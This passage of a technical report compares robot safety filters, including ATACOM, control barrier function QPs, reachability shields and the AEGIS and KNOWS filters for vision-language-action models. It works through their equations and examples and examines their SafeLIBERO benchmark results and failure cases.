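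Two of ATACOM's developers, Puze Liu and Jan Peters, have since worked on another kind of protection for VLAs. *CompliantVLA-adaptor* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to adjust how stiffly the arm reacts during contact. This helps with tasks in which the robot has to touch things and could press too hard, where keeping a minimum distance would not help. Other groups have developed safety layers for VLAs based on control barrier functions, including *VLSA* and *Your Model Already Knows* (2026).

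Using ATACOM with a newer policy could also require converting the policy's output. *CompliantVLA-adaptor* describes three recent VLAs (π0.5, RDT and OpenVLA-OFT) as typically producing positions, whereas both 2025 experiments used velocities. An engineer could convert a target position into a velocity by multiplying the remaining distance by a constant, then pass the velocity to ATACOM.

The robot would then behave differently after a correction. With velocities, a hand that the layer has slowed down stays behind for the rest of the chunk. With positions, the next target stays where it was, so the hand can catch up once the way is clear. But a target inside an obstacle would keep pulling the hand towards it, and the commanded velocity would stay high while the hand was blocked. The layer should be able to keep the hand out of the obstacle if its model is accurate, but neither of the 2025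 papers tested this.

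## How does ATACOM differ from other safety filters?

The best-known alternative to ATACOM is a filter that uses a control barrier function (CBF). It needs the same kind of robot model and limits, but it changes the nominal action only when that action would approach a limit too fast. Reachability-based shields allow an action only if they have verified that the robot can still stop safely afterwards.

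### The barrier condition

A CBF is a function h(s) that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its boundary. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, require

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of decrease also approaches zero, so the robot can't cross the boundary.

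Some earlier methods required dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere. This is safe but restrictive, because a robot two metres from a wall could never move any closer. By Nagumo's theorem, the robot has to meet this requirement only at the boundary. The function α tightens the limit on dh/dt gradually as the robot approaches the boundary.

For h to be a valid CBF, at least one command within the robot's limits must satisfy the condition at every state in the region of interest. The filter then has to choose among the permitted commands. The usual choice is the one closest to the nominal action a:

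minimise ‖u − a‖² subject to ∇h · (f + Gu) ≥ −α(h).

This is a quadratic program (QP), an optimisation problem with a squared objective and linear constraints. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the filter in this form, with α(h) = γh for a constant γ.

### An inequality and an equation

Liu and colleagues connect the two methods by setting h = −k = μ, so that the barrier function equals ATACOM's slack. The rate dh/dt is then −(ψ + J_k G u), where ψ is the drift, and the two safety conditions become

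CBF: ψ + J_k G u ≤ α(μ)

ATACOM: ψ + J_k G u = −α(μ) u_μ.

The control barrier function (CBF) condition is ATACOM's equation with the virtual command u_μ restricted to values of −1 or more. In ATACOM, u_μ instead can't be longer than the nominal action if there is no drift and the robot is safe. Under these conditions, ATACOM's commands also satisfy a CBF condition, with α multiplied by the maximum length of the nominal action.

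ATACOM and the filter that solves a quadratic program (QP) keep the robot safe for much the same reason, but ATACOM calculates its command directly instead of searching for one.

Other safety filters can also use direct formulas. With a single constraint, the QP's solution subtracts just enough of the nominal action to satisfy the inequality. Ames and colleagues also derive a closed-form solution for a program with one safety constraint and one performance goal. With dozens of constraints, a filter normally needs a numerical solver, but this can still be fast. Ames and colleagues cite QP controllers that ran at 200 to 1,000 steps per second on a walking robot and on scale-model cars.

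### Back to the wall

For the point robot in front of the wall, h is the distance μ. With γ = 10, the CBF condition becomes u_x ≤ 10μ, so the filter commands the smaller of a_x and 10μ. The table compares the resulting speeds towards the wall, in metres per second, when the policy commands 0.5. The values are original calculations.

| Distance to wall | CBF, γ = 10 | CBF, γ = 5 | ATACOM, exponential, β = 10 |
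|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 10 cm | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 5 cm | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 2 cm | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 1 cm | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With γ = 10, the CBF filter interferes less. It doesn't change the approach until the robot is 5 centimetres away, and unlike ATACOM, it never slows a retreat. In the middle of the 10-centimetre corridor, it leaves the crossing speed at 0.5, while ATACOM reduces it to 0.21.

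With the CBF filter, the robot keeps its full speed until it is closer to the wall than with ATACOM, which leaves less margin for a late command or an error in the distance. An engineer can make the robot slow down earlier by choosing a smaller γ. With γ = 5, the CBF filter produces nearly the same approach speeds as ATACOM and still doesn't slow the retreat.

The CBF filter caps the speed, while ATACOM scales it, and tuning can't remove this difference. Suppose a policy already commands a low speed of 0.1 metres per second at 1 centimetre from the wall. The CBF filter with γ = 10 leaves this unchanged, but ATACOM cuts it to about 0.01 metres per second. The cap seems more suitable for a hand that has to set something down gently on a table.

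ATACOM's scaling helps during learning. At 1 centimetre, the CBF filter reduces commands of 0.2, 0.5 and 2 metres per second to 0.1, so a small change in the command has no effect and the policy gets no gradient in that direction. With ATACOM, a larger command still gives a slightly larger speed. Liu and colleagues also stress that they can differentiate their formula directly, whereas a QP needs a special differentiable solver. These advantages matter little for a generalist policy that nobody trains through the safety layer.

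Scaling also helped in the earlier example of a π0 action chunk that moves the hand down and then up, because it returned the hand to the planned height. A CBF filter with γ = 10 would block most of the descent but none of the ascent, leaving the hand about 15 centimetres too high.

The inequality needs no drift clipping when the wall moves. If the wall approaches at 0.2 metres per second, the limit becomes u_x ≤ 10μ − 0.2. Under this limit, a robot that would otherwise stand still starts to retreat when the wall is 2 centimetres away, whereas under ATACOM it is already retreating slowly at 10 centimetres. If the wall moves away at the same speed, the limit rises to 10μ + 0.2, which doesn't force the robot to follow.

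### Disturbances and recovery

CBFs also have a theorem on disturbances similar to ATACOM's. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a robot with bounded disturbances stays in a slightly enlarged safe set. For α(h) = γh and a distance constraint, an unknown velocity error of at most ω allows a violation of at most ω/γ. With an error of 0.02 metres per second and γ = 10, the violation is at most 2 millimetres, the same as ATACOM's bound with λ = 10.

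The condition also brings the robot back after a violation if h and α are defined for negative values. One centimetre past the wall, h is −0.01, so the filter with γ = 10 requires a return speed of at least 0.1 metres per second. Ames and colleagues prove that the safe set attracts the robot under this condition. A linear α uses the same constant for approach and recovery, whereas ATACOM uses β for approach and λ for recovery. An engineer could also use two constants in a CBF filter by giving α a different slope on each side of zero.

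ATACOM still lacks a version for controllers that hold each command for a fixed time, but CBF theory has one. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) uses the condition h(next) ≥ (1 − γ_d)h(now), where γ_d is at most 1. In the wall example, holding the command u_x = 10μ for a fifteenth of a second covers two thirds of the remaining distance, which corresponds to γ_d = 0.67. Because this is below 1, the robot stays safe at each step.

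### The quadrotor comparison

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on a simulated Crazyflie 2, a small drone with four rotors. The drone had to follow a target along a figure of eight without hitting the walls. A policy learned the task by reinforcement learning, with a reward that was highest when the drone was at the target.

A limit on position alone wouldn't work for the drone or other robots controlled by acceleration. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that the CBF condition also has to depend directly on the command. Liu and colleagues combined the height limits with the vertical speed, and limited the drone's tilt according to its distance from the side walls.

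The researchers ran the CBF filter with two solvers, OSQP, which is not differentiable, and CvxpyLayers, which is. They tested every version in an ideal simulator and with random disturbances, measuring the final policy's reward, the share of safe episodes over all of training, and the time per action step. They report that ATACOM was safer, coped better with disturbances and needed less computation. They show the results only in a chart, without comparing the rewards in the text. ATACOM's speed saved only about 7 minutes in 5 hours of training because the learning algorithm took most of the time.

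They attribute the difference in safety to ATACOM adjusting the action as the drone approaches the boundary, whereas the QP changes it only "after a violation occurs". If "violation" means crossing the limit, this isn't true of the CBF condition defined above. With γ = 10 and a command of 0.5 metres per second, the filter starts braking 5 centimetres before the wall. The statement is true if "violation" means breaking the CBF condition itself, because the filter does nothing until the nominal action would break that inequality. However, this usually happens while the robot is still inside the safe set.

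The explanation would also fit a filter that enforces dh/dt ≥ 0 only at the boundary. With such a filter, a robot reaches the boundary at full speed and can be past it before the next control step. Ames and colleagues describe invariance control, an older family of methods that applies conditions only at the boundary. They note that its commands jump there and that the robot may chatter, or switch rapidly back and forth. They designed their own condition to avoid this.

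A very steep α behaves in almost the same way when the control rate is limited. With γ = 100 and 50 steps per second, a robot 8 millimetres from the wall may move at up to 0.8 metres per second, so the filter doesn't change a command of 0.5 metres per second. The filter reacts one step later, when the robot is already 2 millimetres past the wall.

The simplified QP in Liu and colleagues' discussion adds to the uncertainty because its constraint, ψ + J_k u ≤ 0, has no α term. This constraint would stop the robot from ever getting closer to a wall if it were enforced everywhere, and would produce the late reaction they describe if it were enforced only at the limit. The drone results therefore support ATACOM over the CBF filter in the test, but it is unclear whether they would hold for a well-tuned one. Repeating the test with several values of γ would help to settle this.

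### When no command satisfies every limit

A valid CBF always leaves at least one permitted command, but engineers often combine several limits, or choose h without checking what the motors can do. The QP can then become infeasible, meaning that no command satisfies all its constraints, as Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*. For linear systems, they derive tests that determine in advance which states have a solution. In some cases they also replace the solver with an exact formula that clips the command.

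Ames and colleagues show how such conflicts arise with adaptive cruise control. A car has to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car in front, so h = D − 1.8v, where D is the distance and v the speed. When h is zero, a car travelling at 22 metres per second behind one travelling at 10 has to brake at (22 − 10)/1.8 = 6.7 metres per second squared. In simulation, their first controller exceeded typical comfort limits on acceleration and braking. They then built barrier functions that take the maximum braking into account, so the car slows down while gentle braking is still enough. ATACOM's constraints need the same careful design.

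If a conflict remains, the engineer can relax the QP by letting a constraint fail by an amount δ and adding a penalty for δ to the objective. Ames and colleagues relax only the performance goal, such as the cruising speed, and keep the safety constraint hard. Relaxing the safety constraint too would guarantee that the QP always returns a command, but it can weaken safety even where there is no conflict.

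Suppose the wall filter minimises (u_x − 0.5)² + pδ² subject to u_x ≤ 10μ + δ. With p = 1, a robot touching the wall would move into it at 0.25 metres per second and come to rest 5 centimetres past the limit. With p = 100, it would stop half a millimetre past the limit. A large enough penalty on δ instead of δ² would keep the robot out of the wall.

ATACOM's least-squares solution is closely related to that of a relaxed QP. When two walls closed in on the robot at 0.3 and 0.1 metres per second, both violations grew at 0.2 metres per second under ATACOM. A relaxed QP with large, equal penalties on both δ² terms gives the same result, but its penalties make priorities easy to set. If the faster "wall" is a person and the slower one a foam cushion, weighting the person's limit 100 times as heavily slows the growth of that violation to 0.004 metres per second, while the robot presses into the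 cushion at about 0.4.

Unlike ATACOM's formula, a QP also lets an engineer add the motor limits as hard constraints, so that the robot can carry out any command the QP returns.

Neither compromise is safe by itself, because the robot still breaks at least one limit. A relaxed QP and ATACOM both return a command that looks ordinary, so the rest of the software may not detect the conflict. With a strict QP, the solver reports that there is no solution, which can trigger an emergency stop. An engineer could get a similar warning from ATACOM by monitoring the virtual commands, which become extremely large when the limits leave the robot almost no room to move.

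### Shields that keep a way to stop

ATACOM and the usual CBF filter both choose each action without looking ahead. English and colleagues criticise CBF filters for this because it can lead a robot into a state with no safe action left. A reachability-based shield avoids the problem by always keeping a plan already checked for safety.

In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) built such a shield for a six-joint arm on a desk with a person working beside it. The policy chooses a new target for the joints every 200 milliseconds, and the shield runs every 4 milliseconds.

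1. It plans an intended trajectory towards the policy's target.
2. It takes the next short step of that trajectory and adds a failsafe trajectory, which brakes the arm to a complete stop along the same path.
3. It calculates all the space that the arm will occupy until it stops, and all the space that the person could reach in that time.
4. If the two don't overlap, the arm carries out the step. If they do, the arm follows the last failsafe trajectory that passed the check.

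The safety proof is by induction. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe. At each step, the arm either continues with a newly verified way to stop or carries out the stop verified earlier. The shield therefore always has a command to give, even when the policy's action is unacceptable.

To make the check fast, Thumm and Althoff enclose the arm's links and the person's body parts in capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends. Two capsules overlap if their centre lines are closer than the sum of their radii. One check takes half a millisecond on average.

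The shield assumes only that no part of the person's body moves faster than 2 metres per second, a value from an industrial safety standard. It doesn't predict what the person will do. ATACOM instead relies on an estimate of the person's current velocity.

The worst-case assumption requires a lot of space. With Thumm and Althoff's braking limits, a joint turning at its top speed of 2 radians per second needs about 0.23 seconds to stop. A hand could move 45 centimetres in that time, so the arm has to slow down well before anyone is close. The high checking rate helps, as *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out. If the shield approved each 200-millisecond action as a whole, it would have to allow for another 40 centimetres of human movement.

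Thumm and Althoff tested the shield in simulation, using a motion capture recording of a person who walks up to the table and works with a wrench. They varied the person's position and starting time slightly. In the first experiment, the arm had to reach random targets. Without the shield, it hit the person while moving in about 20% of episodes. With the shield, it never did. The final success rate was about 65% either way. In about 10% of the shielded episodes, the person walked into the stationary arm, which Thumm and Althoff count as a safe collision. The remaining 25% ran out of time, mostly because the person was blocking the way.

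In the second experiment, the person stood on the shortest path to the target. The policy without a shield still collided in about a quarter of episodes late in training and never learned to reach the target. With the shield, the policy learned to go around the person, probably because collisions no longer ended episodes early.

The guarantee also assumes that the shield knows the person's position within a known error, for example from motion capture, and, in this version, that the arm follows its planned trajectory exactly. The shield also needs a state that is safe indefinitely. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) expresses this requirement as a set of "invariably safe" states that the robot can reach from any state. For an arm on a desk, a full stop qualifies if it is acceptable for a person to touch the arm. Switching off a drone's rotors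 in flight does not qualify, because the drone would fall. In the corridor example, a shield that treats standing still as safe would let the robot drive past the only exit, stop, and be hit by the cart.

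## How well do barrier filters protect vision-language-action models, and what do they miss?

The filters and shields in the last section received obstacle positions from a simulator, motion capture or an engineer. A VLA in a kitchen has only camera images and an instruction, so its filter must also determine which objects the robot should avoid and which one it should touch.

Three recent systems add CBF filters to π0.5. AEGIS uses a vision-language model to identify which object to avoid, a second system infers the robot's target from the VLA's attention, and a third corrects a whole action chunk while the VLA is still generating it. All three greatly reduced collisions in simulation, but the robot still hit something in 17% to 31% of episodes.

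All three were tested on SafeLIBERO, a benchmark that *VLSA* introduced with AEGIS in December 2025. A simulated Franka arm does tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate, with an extra object close to the target (level I) or across the arm's path (level II). The 16 tasks are divided into four suites, and those in the Long suite have several steps. Each task is run 50 times at each level, for a total of 1,600 episodes. A collision doesn't end an episode, so a robot can knock over a bottle and still succeed. Without a filter, π0.5 collided in more than four out of five episodes.

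### AEGIS: avoiding one named object

AEGIS turns an image and an instruction into a corrected action in five steps.

1. GLM-4.5V, a vision-language model, receives the instruction and a camera image and names the one object most likely to get in the way, such as a red milk carton.
2. GroundingDINO, a detector that finds objects from a written description, draws a rectangle around it.
3. Depth readings from two cameras turn the pixels in the rectangle into points in space. The software discards points outside the workspace, then the fifth of the points farthest from their common centre, and finally everything except the largest cluster.
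4. The system fits the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining points. A second ellipsoid, with half-axes of 6, 12 and 11 centimetres, covers the robot's hand.
5. At each control step, a QP changes the nominal action as little as possible while satisfying dh/dt ≥ −10h.

To calculate h, AEGIS places a plane against the hand's ellipsoid and measures the distance from the plane to the obstacle's ellipsoid. If the plane separates the ellipsoids, this distance can't be larger than the true gap between them. The controller keeps adjusting the plane to bring the distance close to the true gap, so that the filter doesn't restrict the robot more than necessary.

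The filter intervenes late. In the simulation, a command of 1 moves the hand at 0.2 metres per second. If commands along the direction of approach don't exceed 1, the filter starts to slow the hand only 2 centimetres before contact. If the ellipsoid were 2 centimetres too small on that side, the hand would have no distance left to brake.

AEGIS reduced collisions from 81.3% of episodes to 22.1% and raised task success from 50.9% to 68.1% when the robot's hand could move but not rotate. When the hand could also rotate, collisions fell from 82.9% to 31.1% and success rose from 57.8% to 67.5%. Success could rise because π0.5 alone often knocked an obstacle in front of the object it was supposed to pick up.

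Solving the QP took 0.356 milliseconds per step, less than 2% of the control cycle. That time doesn't include the vision-language model, which is too slow to run at every step. According to *Your Model Already Knows*, filters of this kind therefore choose their obstacles only once, at the start of an episode.

The paper has no ablations, which test a system by removing or replacing one component at a time. For example, giving AEGIS the obstacle's true position would have shown how many of the remaining collisions came from perception. The researchers also ran AEGIS on a real Franka arm, with two tasks and two obstacle arrangements for each. They published videos in which π0.5 alone hits the obstacles and AEGIS avoids them, but reported no success or collision rates.

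### Finding the target in the VLA's own attention

The attention-guided filter, called KNOWS, appeared in June 2026. It reverses AEGIS's approach by identifying the object the robot is trying to reach and treating everything else as an obstacle.

A VLA such as π0.5 is a transformer, a network whose many attention heads each calculate how strongly one part of the data should draw on another. *Your Model Already Knows* reports that a few heads in π0.5 consistently link the action being generated to the part of the image that shows the target. The researchers logged every head during four episodes to find the best one, then used that head (head 3 in layer 12) for all the tests.

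At the start of an episode, a segmentation model outlines all movable objects, and the system fits an ellipsoid around each. At every later step, the system updates the ellipsoids' positions but keeps their shapes. It then adds up the attention on each object over the last few steps and divides by the object's area in the image, so that large objects don't score higher just because of their size. The filter treats the highest-scoring object as the target if its score is clearly above the next highest. Otherwise, it treats all the objects as obstacles, including the target.

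For each obstacle, the barrier function is

h = n·(c_R − c_O) − √(nᵀQ_R n) − √(nᵀQ_O n),

where c_R and c_O are the centres of the hand's and the obstacle's ellipsoids, Q_R and Q_O describe their shapes, and n is a direction of length one. The first term is the distance between the centres along n, and the other two are how far each ellipsoid extends in that direction. A QP then corrects the hand's movement and rotation. If no correction satisfies every constraint, the hand stops for that step.

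The researchers call h a practical safety margin, not a formal certificate. That seems too modest for any single moment, because whenever h is positive, a plane separates the two ellipsoids and they can't overlap. The method is weaker at controlling how h changes between steps, because the QP uses a linear approximation of h and a separate controller carries out the command with some error. The QP also has no term for the obstacle's motion, so it treats a moving obstacle as stationary at its latest position.

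To test moving obstacles, the researchers added a third level to SafeLIBERO, in which an obstacle moves in a straight line for 1.5 seconds and then stops. They compared KNOWS with π0.5 alone and with a "naive" filter, which receives the obstacle's exact position at the start of the episode and never updates it. The table averages their results over the four suites.

| | Stationary: collisions / success | Moving: collisions / success |
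|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 82% / 56% | 76% / 69% |
| Naive filter | 21% / 70% | 71% / 64% |
| KNOWS | 27% / 69% | 27% / 69% |

With moving obstacles, the naive filter hardly reduced collisions because it protected a place that the obstacle had left. KNOWS collided 44 percentage points less often. With stationary obstacles, KNOWS collided more often than the naive filter in seven of the eight combinations of suite and level, because it had to estimate positions that the naive filter knew exactly.

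The comparison doesn't show how much the attention head itself contributes, because KNOWS also tracks objects, avoids more of them and uses cameras instead of exact positions. Testing a version of KNOWS that is given the true target at every step would help measure that contribution.

Extracting the attention takes 0.8 milliseconds, but the complete filter takes an average of 49.3 milliseconds per step, mostly to find and track the objects. At 20 steps per second, each step can take at most 50 milliseconds, so some steps presumably take too long. π0.5 takes another 243 milliseconds to generate each chunk, or about 30 per action when the robot uses eight actions from it. A real robot would therefore have to run the policy and the filter in parallel to keep up, whereas a simulator can wait for both to finish.

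### Correcting a chunk while the VLA generates it

AEGIS and KNOWS correct an action after the VLA has generated it. In July 2026, English and colleagues proposed correcting the whole action chunk while the VLA is generating it.

This is possible because π0.5 uses flow matching. It starts with a chunk of ten random actions and turns it into a sensible one in ten small steps. In each step, the network calculates a direction v in which to change the chunk A, and the software adds a small multiple of v to A. English and colleagues insert a safety check after each of these steps:

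1. Add up the velocities in the current chunk to predict where the hand will be after each of the ten actions.
2. For each predicted position, calculate the clearance Bⱼ, which is the distance to the obstacle minus a margin of 1 centimetre.
3. Check that Bⱼ ≥ 0.1 Bⱼ₋₁ for every action j, so that no single action uses up more than 90% of the remaining clearance.
4. If the check fails, find the smallest change to the chunk that satisfies the condition, and add it before the network's next step.

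Suppose that each of the ten actions in a chunk moves the hand 1 centimetre straight towards an obstacle 6 centimetres away. A filter that looks only one action ahead would leave the first few actions unchanged and then brake hard. The smallest correction to the whole chunk shortens each action by about 4 millimetres, so the hand slows down from the start. The network can then use its remaining steps to adjust the rest of the chunk to the correction, which English and colleagues consider the main advantage of their method.

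Each correction takes less than a millisecond to compute, so ten corrections with one obstacle would add at most about 10 milliseconds per chunk.

The robot collided in 17.2% of episodes and completed 81.6% of its tasks. On the Long suite, it succeeded in 76.8% of episodes, compared with 43.8% for AEGIS. But at level II of a task that required picking up a bowl from between two other objects, it succeeded in only 70%, compared with 88% for AEGIS. English and colleagues explain that the obstacle forced the arm's joints into unusual positions. Like *VLSA*, their paper compares complete systems without ablations. Testing a version that corrected only the finished chunk would show whether correcting during generation matters or whether looking ten actions ahead is enough.

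### Which results can be compared

The results look as if they form a ranking, but the tests differed in ways that affect both collisions and success.

| | AEGIS | KNOWS | Chunk guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle positions | From cameras, once | From cameras, every step | From the simulator |
| Objects to avoid | One | All except the target | Known obstacles |
| Corrections | Movement, with or without rotation | Movement and rotation | Movement only |
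| Limit on steps (Long suite) | 300 (550) | 300 (550) | Apparently longer |

The AEGIS and KNOWS papers each compare their filter with π0.5 alone on the same tasks and under the same conditions, so the results clearly show that the filters prevent many collisions.

The results for chunk guidance and AEGIS aren't directly comparable. English and colleagues took obstacle positions from the simulator to test the control method separately from perception, while AEGIS had to find the obstacle in camera images. Their figures for AEGIS match the version in which the hand couldn't rotate, and they don't state whether their own policy had the same restriction.

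The limit on episode length appears to differ too. The AEGIS tests ended episodes in the Object suite after 300 steps. With chunk guidance, episodes in this suite lasted 306 steps on average, and in one task 484. English and colleagues must have allowed more time or counted steps differently. Extra time can turn a failure into a success, so some of the 13.5-point gain in task success over AEGIS may have nothing to do with safety.

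They also judged collisions by objects' positions at the end of an episode, so a touch that moved nothing may not have counted, whereas KNOWS counted any contact with an obstacle.

AEGIS and KNOWS are easier to compare. With a freely rotating hand and stationary obstacles, π0.5 alone collided in 83% of episodes in one paper and 82% in the other, and its success rates were also similar, so the conditions were probably close. Collisions fell to 31% of episodes with AEGIS and 27% with KNOWS, but a difference this small could come from details of the two set-ups.

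The naive filter is a more useful comparison because it works much like AEGIS with perfect perception, and it still collided in 21% of episodes. If the comparison holds, perception errors explain only about a third of AEGIS's remaining collisions. *VLSA* attributes those collisions mainly to perception, but also says that the filter protects only the hand, so other parts of the arm can hit things. This second cause may matter more than it sounds, since chunk guidance also used exact positions and protected only the hand, and it collided in 17% of episodes.

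All three filters have this gap because the VLA commands the hand, and a separate controller decides how the joints move. *Your Model Already Knows* suggests modelling this controller or moving the safety layer to a lower level. ATACOM works at that lower level, so it can limit the elbow as well as the hand.

The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* lists standardised evaluation among the field's open problems. Even a shared benchmark doesn't solve this problem when each group chooses its own time limit and definition of a collision.

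### Avoiding the wrong object

Even a correct QP can't protect against a hazard that isn't in its constraints. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Runtime Feedback Through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models*, found an example when they checked AEGIS on VLA-Arena, another simulated benchmark. The hazard was a candle in one task and a stove in the other, but the vision-language model named a black wine bottle in both. The rest of the system worked normally, finding hundreds or thousands of points on an object, fitting its ellipsoid and correcting the robot's motion at 9 steps in one run and 31 in the other. The QP always had a solution, so nothing in the controller indicated a problem.

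This preliminary check covered only two runs, so it doesn't show how often AEGIS chooses the wrong object. But it does show that a filter can be active and appear to work without protecting anything that matters. AEGIS is also designed to select only one object, so it ignores a second hazard even when it identifies the first correctly.

KNOWS avoids this problem by treating everything except the target as an obstacle, but it depends on the policy to choose the target. If someone asks for the salt and π0.5 reaches for a wine glass by mistake, its attention is likely to be on the glass, so the filter would remove the glass from the list of obstacles just as the hand approaches it. The vision-language model in AEGIS can also make mistakes, but they may not coincide with the policy's.

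The attention data suggest that such errors could matter. In 80 episodes from the Long suite, the researchers recorded the chosen head's attention without using it for control. Early in the episode, attention on the target was higher in successful runs than in failed ones. If one success and one failure were picked at random, the success would have the higher early attention 93% of the time. Low early attention could therefore warn that a run is likely to fail, but it also means the filter's information about the target is poorest in the runs where the policy is already struggling.

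### Objects that the cameras measure badly

The theorem for AEGIS assumes that the ellipsoid encloses the whole obstacle. The system can break this assumption itself, because it discards the outer fifth of the measured points before fitting the ellipsoid. This removes stray readings, but it can also remove the points on a mug's handle.

For a simple shape, the loss is small. Trimming might remove the top and bottom 2 centimetres of an upright can 8 centimetres wide and 20 centimetres tall. By a calculation made for this report, the smallest ellipsoid around the rest would still cover the middle of the lid but leave the outer 6 millimetres or so exposed. *VLSA* lists excessive filtering of the points among the causes of collisions.

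Chunk guidance has exact positions but uses an approximate distance. English and colleagues measure the gap from the point where a line from the hand's centre to the obstacle's centre leaves the hand's ellipsoid, rather than from the ellipsoid's closest point to the obstacle. This is quick to compute but can only overstate the gap, much like the printed formula for ATACOM's box constraint. For an obstacle with a radius of 4 centimetres, centred 9 centimetres from the hand's centre along the hand's short axis and 10 along its long axis, the method gives a gap of 1.6 centimetres. The true gap is about 0.95 centimetres, just below the required margin of 1 centimetre.

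Moving objects cause further errors. KNOWS fixes each ellipsoid's shape at the start, so if a tall bottle falls over, the filter moves an upright ellipsoid to the bottle's new centre and leaves both ends unprotected. When the arm hides an object from the camera, KNOWS keeps the object at its last known position, which works for a stationary bottle but not for a person's hand that moves behind the arm.

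### When the harm isn't a collision

A filter that only prevents collisions can still let a robot spill a full cup of water on a laptop, and could even cause the spill. If AEGIS or KNOWS can rotate the hand, the smallest correction that avoids a bottle may tilt the cup, and the QP does not represent whether the hand is holding a full cup or a dry sponge.

Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, built a CBF filter for such cases. It creates a 3D map of the scene from depth images and labels each object by comparing it with a list of 200 household categories. A language model then receives a description of the scene, the object in the robot's hand and each of the surrounding objects in turn. It answers three questions:

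- Where must the held object not go in relation to the other object? The system knows 12 relations, including above, under and around.
- Does the robot need to be cautious near that object?
- May the robot rotate what it is holding?

For a cup of water and a laptop, the answers are that the robot must not move the cup above the laptop, should be cautious, and should limit rotation. For a sponge, the robot may pass over the laptop.

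The filter translates each answer into mathematics. To forbid the space above the laptop, it copies the laptop's measured points, moves the copy up beyond the robot's reach, and fits a smooth closed shape around both sets. The shape is a superquadric, which can range from an ellipsoid to a box with rounded edges. In coordinates aligned with the shape, its function is

g = ((x/a₁)^(2/ε₂) + (y/a₂)^(2/ε₂))^(ε₂/ε₁) + (z/a₃)^(2/ε₁).

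The numbers a₁, a₂ and a₃ set the shape's size, and ε₁ and ε₂ set how box-like it is. Since g is 1 on the surface and larger outside, h = g − 1 can serve as a barrier function.

"Caution" changes the function α in the CBF condition so the hand must approach the forbidden region more slowly. The rotation limit changes the filter's settings so that it resists turning the hand. The filter also includes ordinary constraints against collisions with the surroundings and with the arm itself, and it corrects joint velocities.

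Brunke and colleagues tested the filter on a real robot arm in a kitchen, with either a person or learned diffusion policies controlling the arm. They report that the filter satisfied the semantic constraints in these demonstrations. The policies weren't VLAs, so the tests don't show how a VLA would react to an invisible barrier above a laptop.

The guarantee covers only what the language model has identified. If the model fails to identify that the cup is full, or the labelling step mistakes the laptop for a book, the CBF will enforce the wrong rule. A person could check the list of constraints before the robot starts, which is easier than checking a neural network's motions.

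Some harms can't be handled by keeping things apart. Cui and colleagues examined VLA-Arena tasks in which the robot must keep something inside its container. In one of these tasks, the software identified the water itself as the hazard, but moving the hand away from the water doesn't keep it in the cup. AEGIS changed none of the 196 action chunks it checked. In other tasks, the robot received a penalty for every moment near a candle or stove, but the object it had to pick up usually started inside that zone. A trial filter that pushed the robot out of the zone cut success on one task from 48% to 8%, and the penalty fell because the robot no longer finished its work.

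### What repeated corrections do to the policy

Even when a filter avoids the right object, the VLA still has to complete the task from wherever the correction leaves the robot. *VLSA* describes episodes in which AEGIS steered the hand over an obstacle, to a height that was rare in the training data. π0.5 then behaved erratically and failed to get back to its goal.

This fits the results for long tasks, which give the robot more chances to drift from familiar states. When the hand could rotate freely, AEGIS lowered success on the Long suite from 54.3% to 46.3%, although it raised success on the other three suites. KNOWS lowered success at every level of the Long suite, for example from 47% to 35% at level II. Success also fell with π0 and ATACOM when several obstacles stood in the way.

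Cui and colleagues found larger losses when they ran AEGIS on ten VLA-Arena tasks in which the robot had to pick up a fruit or vegetable without disturbing protected objects such as bottles. The benchmark adds a cost at every step with forbidden contact, so one long contact can produce a high total. The table shows the results for π0.5 on five of the tasks, excluding any cost already present in the starting position.

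| Task | π0.5 alone: success / cost | With AEGIS: success / cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lemon, level 1 | 83% / 35.87 | 78% / 0.01 |
| Tomato, level 1 | 85% / 37.01 | 94% / 7.99 |
| Tomato, level 2 | 74% / 53.07 | 29% / 21.20 |
| Onion, level 2 | 81% / 0.07 | 1% / 0.00 |
| Apple, level 2 | 8% / 65.89 | 7% / 89.26 |

On the easier lemon and tomato tasks, AEGIS worked as a filter should. On the harder onion task, there was almost no contact to prevent, and AEGIS reduced the success rate to nearly zero. In the run that Cui and colleagues describe in detail, π0.5 kept moving the hand towards the onion while AEGIS kept moving it away from the nearby bottles. AEGIS corrected the motion continuously from step 40 to step 88, and the robot eventually ran out of time.

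The size of the hand's ellipsoid may help to explain this. In *VLSA*, the ellipsoid is 24 centimetres across at its widest. If its wide side faces a bottle with a radius of 4 centimetres at the same height, their centres have to stay at least 16 centimetres apart. If the onion is closer to the bottle than that, the robot can't reach it in that orientation without violating the constraint, even though a real gripper might fit easily. Turning the narrow side towards the bottle would reduce the distance to 10 centimetres, but the policy would have to account for this.

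A stronger filter wouldn't solve the problem, because the policy would keep commanding the blocked motion. Correcting chunks during generation may help, since the network can adapt the rest of its plan. English and colleagues' high success rate on long tasks is consistent with this, but their robot took longer than AEGIS in three of the four suites. They attribute the delays mainly to the VLA outputting neutral actions when its images contained little useful information.

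### FailBank: learning from the filter's corrections

Cui and colleagues instead change the policy. Their four-stage method, FailBank (September 2026), records what a filter would have done and trains the VLA to do it without being corrected.

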